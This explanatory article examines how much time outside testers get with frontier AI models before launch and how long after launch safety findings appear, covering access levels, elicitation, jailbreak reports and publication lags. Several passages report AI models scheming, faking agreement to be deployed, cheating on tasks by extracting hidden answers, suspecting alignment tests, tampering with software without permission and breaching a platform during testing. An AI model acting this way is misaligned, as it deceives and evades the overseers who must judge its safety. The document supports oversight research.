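# The gap between frontier AI model launches and external safety testing

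## Launches, outside testers and the time between them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Each company chooses its own launch date, the day the general public or any paying customer can start using the model. Beforehand, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, and the company usually publishes the results at launch in a system card, its report on the model's capabilities, risks and tests. Many companies also give early access to outside testers, people or organizations they do not employ. That access is mostly voluntary, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and some testers told the outlet in July that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes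 days instead of weeks.

The practice goes back to GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, and in between asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became the non-profit METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In November 2023 the British government gathered other governments and the leading companies at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes that week, and the companies endorsed government testing before launch in general terms. Around the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks before releasing a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but the text set no minimum number of days for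 those evaluations.

### From the last checkpoints to later updates

Training a frontier model takes months, and the developer saves versions, called checkpoints, along the way. Late in the process, the developer adds safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding filters that scan users' inputs and the model's outputs. Outside testers who start at this stage are testing a system that is still changing. OpenAI launched a preview version of o1 on 12 September 2024, and outside testers used a series of checkpoints from early August onwards, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card*. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a later one on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September.

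Small differences between checkpoints can matter. The final version of o1-preview solved 7.3% of professional-level hacking exercises, compared with 2.5% for a near-final version, and 43.0% of high-school-level exercises, compared with 26.7%. Anthropic later gave the British institute two checkpoints of its model Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. An accurate test of an early checkpoint can therefore understate the capabilities of the model customers eventually get.

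A company's staff generally use a new model before anyone can buy it, often for months, according to the advocacy newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Outside testers have seldom had access during this period. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that they should, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue aims nobody gave it. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent any of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a schedule independent of launches. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public learning of it.

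Some developers next make a limited release, which opens the model to a chosen group of users before launch or instead of it. Outside testers may belong to that group. After launch anyone can test the model, but only the version on sale, with its safeguards on and a limit on how fast each customer can send requests. The developer can keep changing the model and its filters, so a finding about the launch version may no longer hold a month later. With an open-weight model, however, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and the developer cannot take them back.

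### Three intervals

Three measures describe the gap. The testing window is the number of days outside testers can use a model before its launch. The reporting lag runs from launch to the publication of an outside finding, and is zero if both happen on the same day. The exposure period runs from launch until a given flaw is both known and either fixed or contained. The example of an invented model, Alder 2, shows how these measures differ.

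| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Outside testers receive a near-final checkpoint of Alder 2 |
| 12 March | The developer launches the model |
| 21 April | The testers publish a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should prevent |
| 3 May | The developer blocks the jailbreak |

The testing window here is 10 days, the reporting lag 40 and the exposure period 52. Changing one event would change only some of these numbers. If the testers had warned the developer privately and it had blocked the jailbreak on 30 March, the exposure period would fall to 18 days while the reporting lag stayed at 40. If the testers had found the jailbreak before launch and published it on launch day, the reporting lag would be zero, but users could still exploit the flaw for 52 days if the developer took until 3 May to act. If Alder 2 were open-weight, a repaired version in May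 would not fix the copies people had already downloaded, so the exposure period for those copies would have no end.

A model has no single value for any of these measures, because the window depends on the tester, the lag on the finding and the exposure period on the flaw. All three are measured relative to the launch, so they don't cover earlier harm, such as the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during safety testing.

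### Who tests, and what they look for

Two government institutes do much of the official testing, under agreements with developers. One is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The other is CAISI, a centre within the American standards agency NIST, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In 2024 they jointly tested o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and called the outcome "a partial assessment" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

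METR tests mainly what models can do autonomously. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developer and three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. It takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free tokens, the units of text in which they meter a model's use. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model games its overseers to reach a goal. Outside testers also include contractors such as EquiStamp. Chris Canal, who runs it, told Axios about a request to build a harder hacking test from serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

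Academics mostly have to wait for the launch. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz complained that people outside the laboratories had no way to discover, reproduce or verify recent cases in which research models had escaped their test environments. Ordinary users also get access on launch day. They follow no protocol, but they vastly outnumber academics and try things that no test designer thought of.

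Testers give up some of their independence when they get early access from AI developers. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR (2026) wrote that it had changed no conclusions because of this requirement, and that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

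Much of this testing measures dangerous capabilities, including whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a network, or carry out long projects without supervision. Testers also measure how well the safeguards withstand attack. In the o1 tests, automated attacks rewrote requests that the model had at first refused. o1-preview resisted 44% of these attempts, and the smaller o1-mini resisted 15%. Other tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Apollo placed o1-preview in artificial settings where its assigned goal clashed with its developer's, and found that it sometimes pretended to agree so that it would be deployed. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tampered without permission with software that others rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

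Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the model. Capability is best measured without refusals and filters, because a refusal hides what the model can do. Safeguard tests need the final refusals and filters, which developers often finish last, so one early checkpoint will not work for both kinds of test.

### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer grants outside testers into access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. It combines these into three access levels.

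| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": testers send queries and read answers. Includes checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and filters they can switch off | Minimal, such as the standing instructions the model runs under and a list of its safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": adds further training on the testers' own data and the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Substantial, such as a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
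| AL3 | "White-box": adds full access to the model's internal computations | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access helps testers find risks that are hard to detect through queries alone. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester limited to queries needs about 10,000 attempts to see it once, but one who can read the model's output probabilities can estimate the risk from far fewer. Further training can bring out abilities that the model's refusals conceal. With full access, testers can also look for signs inside the model that it is deliberately underperforming.

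Developers have reasons to limit outside testers' access. Outsiders with grey-box access could work out parts of a model's design, and a leaked record of successful attacks would help real attackers. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements and controlled interfaces can deal with most of these risks, and they judge AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. But as of January 2026, they knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Testers often did not get even the 20 business days in the lowest level, a figure from a European code of practice.

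By these standards, METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning, though this was still black-box access in the table's terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Another worry is that developers learn too much about the tests. In a 2026 pilot with the auditing organisation AVERI, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

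Deeper access can only partly make up for a short testing window. Seeing the model's output probabilities lets testers reach firm results from fewer samples, but a large set of internal reports is of little use to a team with five days to read it.

### Why elicitation takes time

A model's first attempt at a task is a poor guide to what it can do, so testers have to draw out its abilities, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, connect the model to tools such as a command line, sample many answers and keep the best, or build a scaffold (software that leads the model through a long task step by step). These methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute, according to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

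METR (2024) describes a procedure in which testers start with basic tools and a decent scaffold, run the model on practice tasks, and read through the failures. Some failures are spurious, such as when the software cut off the instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. These are easy to fix and don't reflect the model's ability. Others look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical concept. The testers fix what they can and rerun the practice tasks, as many times as needed, before moving to the tasks used for the actual evaluation. Every round takes time, and the scaffold that suited the last model may not suit the new one.

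METR had six days to test o1-preview, which was not long enough to say with confidence how capable the model might be. With METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already on sale, but after METR adapted the scaffold, it performed about as well as the best of them. Most of the remaining failures still looked fixable when the six days ended. Charnock and colleagues write that with windows of three weeks or less, testers can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Finding obvious vulnerabilities is still useful, but a short test that finds no problems is weak evidence that the model has none.

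The computing power needed for thorough testing adds to the delay. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measured the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so a fixed budget may hide more capability with each generation. Extra tokens made little difference on a set of medical questions, but where they do help, thorough testing becomes a very large job. The institute's suite has 71 such hacking tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues used five attempts at each, which comes to nearly 18 billion tokens for one model if every attempt uses the full 50 million. Outside testers often share a single connection with a cap on usage.

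Testers then have to interpret the results. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

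## How long after launch outside findings appear

Some outside findings are public on launch day because the testers had early access, while others take years. People often report jailbreaks within a day or two. Tests that run many attacks under fixed conditions tend to take weeks. Academic papers take far longer. In a November 2026 count of 1,845 publications, half came out more than 15 months after the release of the newest model they examined.

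### Jailbreaks in the first days

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after staff and outsiders had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming it, or attacking it to find weaknesses. Within a day, the security companies NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX each claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. NeuralTrust and Tenable obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a safety score of 13.6%, which rose to 57.1% with basic safety instructions added. OpenAI replied that it was continually improving its safeguards, but neither confirmed nor disputed the reports.

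All three companies sell security services, so they had a commercial reason to be first. The results are evidence that GPT-5's safeguards failed, but not that the model made anyone more dangerous, since a Molotov recipe is easy to find elsewhere. The lag also depends on which date one uses. Tenable (2025) broke the model within 24 hours but published its account on 11 August, four days after launch. Red Hot Cyber's *GPT-5 Hacked in 24 Hours* (2025) reports that the researchers who broke GPT-5 in a day had earlier needed two days to break xAI's Grok 4.

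Jailbreaks surface quickly because anyone with an account can look for them, a single success is enough to publish, and old attacks often still work. NeuralTrust and Tenable both adapted techniques that predated GPT-5. In May 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

The significance of an early jailbreak is much harder to establish. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards that passed requests in sensitive areas such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. Shortly afterwards a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around the restrictions, and posted screenshots. Anthropic disputed the claim in comments reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some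 of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, but had not got past the separate filters that guard against the worst misuse. Both accounts are weak evidence, because Anthropic was judging its own product and Pliny's claim rested on a few screenshots.

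According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials heard a second report within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. In response, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could comply only by switching the model off for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

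Anthropic described the flaw as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that works on only a few requests, and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told *The Atlantic* that this was just "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. If the flaw was serious, the shutdown limited its exposure period to about three days. But officials had received the evidence privately, so outsiders could not judge whether the shutdown was justified.

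Skilled testers can also find serious jailbreaks in hours. In April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of red-teaming. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its defences had produced none. CNAS attributes much of the change to an automated attack that UK AISI developed in February, although the two results concern different companies' systems. Six hours is the time spent testing, and the reporting lag depends on when testing starts. UK AISI also broke Fable 5's safeguards within hours, at least for single exchanges, and Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card.

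### Larger tests, a week to two months after launch

On 16 June, a week after Fable 5's launch, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) reported a much larger test. The test covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and made hundreds of thousands of attempts using four families of automated attack. A panel of three AI models then re-judged every apparent success by majority vote. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. The attacks that succeeded were mainly ones that adapt to the model's replies, and Franco concluded that more weaknesses remained than overall success rates suggest. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off on 12 June, so Franco probably had four days or fewer to attack it.

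FAR.AI published a slower and more demanding test on 29 July, 50 days after the launch. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates, for four models tested under identical conditions, how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. These results neither confirm nor refute what Amazon's researchers found in June, because a narrow jailbreak could exist without a universal one and Anthropic may have changed its safeguards between the two tests.

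These tests disagree partly because they define success differently, so any figure for how quickly outsiders break a new model needs a definition of "break". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that jailbreak results depend on the number of attempts, the judge, the defences in place and the kind of attacker the test assumes. Someone had jailbroken Fable 5 by the loosest standard almost as soon as it launched, but after 50 days nobody at FAR.AI had done so by FAR.AI's standard.

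Government reports have taken a similar number of weeks or longer. The joint British and American reports of 2024 came out about two and four weeks after launch, even though the testers had access before launch. CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which it could test only after release, took weeks or months.

### Published research, months to years after launch

Three studies from 2026 measured how long after a model's launch academic papers testing it appear. The papers they counted typically test how well a model answers medical questions or supports a diagnosis, and most do not test safety. The studies are still relevant to safety research because an academic who finds a dangerous flaw and writes it up for a journal goes through the same process.

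*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) draws the 1,845 publications mentioned above from four earlier reviews and new searches. They date from 2023 to 28 November 2026 and compare language models with one another, with people or with a set standard. About three quarters concern health. For each publication, Gabashvili counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the publication's appearance online. The median was 474 days, and the middle half ranged from 284 to 721 days. Preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, appeared much sooner after a model's release than journal articles did.

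| Year of publication | Journal articles, median days since model release | Preprints, median days since model release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 261 | 142 |
| 2024 | 504 | 226 |
| 2025 | 564 | 307 |
| 2026, to 28 November | 569 | 228 |
| All years | 504.5 | 218 |

The figures for 2023 are low partly because ChatGPT launched only at the end of November 2022, so few 2023 papers could have tested a model much more than a year old. The sample also includes only 143 preprints, 17 of them from 2025, and its earlier publications came mostly from reviews and its later ones from searches. Still, the difference between journals and preprints is large in every year.

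Peer review accounts for only part of the delay. In the 545 journal articles for which Gabashvili had usable submission dates, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Most papers published after the same developer had released a newer model had also been submitted after that release. The data don't show whether researchers started late, worked slowly or tried other journals first. Gabashvili found no clear sign that complex evaluations, or those with human judges, took longer, but could identify the type of judge in only 40% of cases. Faster peer review would help, but on these figures the typical journal article would still have appeared more than nine months after the model's release.

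Medical research has fallen further behind model releases. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They could calculate a lag for the 5,775 that named a model in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026. The most rigorous study designs tested the oldest models, with a median lag of seven quarters for randomised trials, compared with one quarter for preprints.

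The longer lag for randomised trials appears to come mainly from the choice of model rather than the time trials take to run. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no more than other designs, though this group included only 22 trials. One family accounts for much of the lag. The 2,070 records that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT have a median lag of eight quarters.

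Researchers are still publishing papers about ChatGPT years after its launch, and each one raises any average of the time from launch to publication, however early the first findings came out. For safety, the wait for the first credible report of a given flaw is a more useful measure. Neither Gabashvili nor Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured that wait, which is probably much shorter than their averages.

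The medical study also found problems that faster publication would not fix. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify the version precisely enough to identify it. Only 2.5% of all records were randomised, controlled or prospective studies, the designs best able to show what happens in clinical use. The share was 0.7% among papers on safety guardrails.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the gap in capability instead of days. It covered 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning, selected from 112,303 candidates published between January 2022 and April 2026. It scored the models on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of the test, or about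 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The comparison uses the date of the test, so the gap doesn't include time spent writing up the results. Some of the gap comes from testing a cheaper model when the developer had a stronger one on sale. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available state when the testing took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. In the 746 scored papers that do give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because authors who record their dates also choose newer models, or because the estimated dates exaggerate the gap.

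The gap can be easy to miss because just over half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general. For safety, this is most misleading when the result is reassuring. A paper that finds a model unable to help with a dangerous task may have tested a weak model, with few tools, long before the paper came out. A jailbreak that works on an old model at least gives later testers something to try on the new one.

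### Developers' own reports

Developers can report soonest because they test before launch and choose when to publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers disclose with what outsiders later find. It scores 186 reports that developers issued with a model's release and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, for detail on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation. It excludes reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which deal with other risks such as biological weapons.

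In this dataset, 87% of the developers' own evaluations came at launch (1,302 instances) and 13% came later (191). The launch count overstates how much developers disclosed, because it is 186 reports multiplied by seven topics and so includes topics on which a developer reported nothing. A table in the paper's appendix counts 873 such blanks. Excluding them leaves 429 instances at launch, about 69% of the total, assuming that all the later instances contain results.

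Later reports tended to be fuller, and some were very late. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did. Environmental impact figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six to 18 months after launch. Reuel and colleagues treat these observations as preliminary because there are so few. They also point out that late reports are less useful because people have already chosen a model by then.

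Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world, to paying subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025. It called the model "experimental" and did not publish a model card, Google's name for a system card, until 16 April, 22 days later. During that time, customers had no published account of the model's safety tests, and outside testers had no official results to compare with their own. Critics said the six-page card contained too little information to judge the model's safety. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

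In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google told *TIME* magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model. It also confirmed that UK AISI had received the model only after the March release. The Seoul commitments included transparency but set no deadline for a safety report, so both readings were possible. Google had also labelled the March release "experimental", which made the launch date open to dispute. The model card was 22 days late if launch means the day paying customers got access, but early if it means the day in June when Google declared the model generally available.

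### Why no single average answers the question

The reporting lag depends heavily on when testers get access. A team that needs ten days to find a flaw can report it on launch day if it had the model for two weeks beforehand, but no sooner than ten days after launch if it got access only then. An average lag across teams would mostly reflect how many of them had early access.

How soon a flaw is found also depends on its type. One transcript can prove that a jailbreak exists, but testers need many runs and careful elicitation to show a rare failure or an ability to carry out long hacking tasks. These will usually be found later, even if the same people look for them with equal effort.

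How soon a finding appears also depends on where it is published. A hacker can post a screenshot within minutes, a security company can publish a blog post within days, and a journal article typically takes more than a year. One finding may also appear several times. Gabashvili counted a preprint and the later journal article as separate publications, which makes sense in a study of publishing but would count the same flaw twice in a study of safety. Private reports, like the one about Fable 5 that reached US officials, may never be counted.

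The hardest problem is that every count leaves out flaws nobody has found. Suppose the invented model Alder 2 launches with ten flaws. Outsiders report six of them on day 2 and two on day 300, and never find the other two. The eight reported flaws have a median lag of 2 days and a mean of about 77. A count taken a month after launch would include only the first six, giving a median and mean of 2 days. Neither count includes the two undiscovered flaws, which may be the most dangerous.

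This bias is greatest for recent models, because slow findings about them have not had time to appear. A model launched a month ago can only have findings with lags of a month or less. If launches become more frequent, a growing share of findings will be about recent models, and the average lag can fall even if testers work no faster.

A better measurement would start from a fixed list of launches. Researchers would follow each model for the same length of time, record the first confirmed finding of each type, and mark models without a finding as "nothing found yet" rather than dropping them. Gabashvili recommends a similar design for tracking preprints to journal publication, and notes that work nobody ever publishes would need a different kind of sample. Even then, "nothing found yet" could mean that a model is safe or that nobody has looked. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators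 concentrate on the most popular models, so for less popular ones it is often more likely that nobody has looked.

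## Voluntary access for outside testers, from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos 5.2

Private agreements determine when most outside testers get a model, what they can do with it and what they can publish. Complaints about rushed testing first drew wide attention in 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. The same month, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's statements that it had relatively little time with o3 and o4-mini and that more elicitation could have raised their scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

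These reports concern different groups of testers, whose time with a model can vary widely. The Post's story was about OpenAI's own tests. Outside red-teamers began work on GPT-4o in early March 2024, more than two months before its launch on 13 May, while METR and Apollo Research evaluated it only after the text version launched. Outside testers also receive different versions of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

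### What the agreements cover

OpenAI uses outside assessments to confirm or add to the evidence for its own safety claims, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This only works if the public sees the testers as independent, so payment is sensitive. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. Its autumn 2026 agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, as is OpenAI's with Transluce, another non-profit. OpenAI will still cover Transluce's computing costs and provide devices and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

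The basic form of access is an API, which lets the testers' software send requests to the model. Some agreements also include documents, interviews or the model's written reasoning. METR and Apollo have been able to read that reasoning in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows why access to a model's reasoning matters. To test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might block its deployment or cause its developer to remove the ability being tested. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The scores alone would have looked like good evidence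 that the model doesn't sandbag. The reasoning weakens that evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

The agreements differ most over publication. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. The same terms applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, which it considered reasonable. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Under such terms, giving testers more private information also lets the company block more of their conclusions.

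Anthropic used a different procedure for its autumn 2026 models. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. For a deeper investigation that October, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

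Agreements can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, including one to allow time for fixes before making findings public. If the model has already launched, the delay lengthens the reporting lag. It can also shorten the time attackers have to exploit a flaw, if the company uses the delay to repair it.

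### Disclosed testing windows

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times that developers and testers have made public, with quotations from their reports. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The table below uses this compilation up to April 2026 and METR's summaries for September 2026.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
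|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
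| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
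| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Many models are missing because nobody disclosed how long the testers had, and those windows may have been longer or shorter than the ones listed. Some of the public figures count days of access, and others count days of work. For example, UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch but had less than a week to evaluate it. The two figures for o3 agree if the system card's figure is in working days. The Gemini entry may not describe a window before launch, because the testers spent weeks on a February checkpoint of a model that Chen dates to February.

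The testing windows in the table don't shrink steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks with the Anthropic models in 2026. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting much less time may have been describing undisclosed windows.

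### GPT-5: four weeks before launch

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until launch, it had the model for 20 business days, which is appropriate for most such tests under a European code of practice. Chen found no documented access window longer than this for a recent model. Microsoft's red team also spent several weeks attacking GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is not an independent tester because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

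OpenAI received METR's preliminary results six days before the launch. This interval matters regardless of how long the testing lasted, because a developer that receives a warning just before launch has little time to investigate it. STREAM, a standard for reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests, includes a rule on reporting how much time there was to consider them.

METR concluded that GPT-5 and models developed incrementally from it were unlikely to pose serious risks by automating AI research or by copying themselves and operating beyond human control. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, it therefore only had to ask whether the new model was a small enough step from GPT-5 for that conclusion to hold. METR received the first checkpoint on 4 November and gave preliminary findings ten days later. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes (range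 75 to 350 minutes), meaning that the model completes tasks that take a person that long half the time. The estimate was in line with the existing trend.

A thorough evaluation can therefore save time on later models, as long as they are similar to the one evaluated. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances of similarity, because an outsider with API access cannot check how a company trained a model. The method also fails when a model is a large advance on the one before it, which is when testing matters most.

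Three security companies claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its launch, despite the long testing window. METR had been studying what the model could do autonomously. Giving one group of testers more time does little to uncover flaws it isn't looking for.

### Claude Opus 4.6: no formal assessment from Apollo

Six months after GPT-5's launch, Apollo Research judged that it would need significant time to develop the experiments for a useful verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, and declined to issue a formal assessment. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the model's launch on 5 February, and a second on 26 January. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than 12 days. UK AISI had three working days, and CAISI had a week.

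Anthropic had already acknowledged a similar problem. It said the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 was arranged at "fairly short notice", with a "very rapid turnaround".

Apollo's decision was more informative than a hurried report that found no problems, which might have looked like approval. Readers of the system card could see that Apollo had not reached a verdict. But the refusal did not prevent the launch, and it left the public without Apollo's view of whether the model schemes.

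METR examined another part of the case for Opus 4.6 after launch. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument using non-public material from Anthropic. In May, when customers had been using Opus 4.6 for three months, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though it did not say that the model was dangerous.

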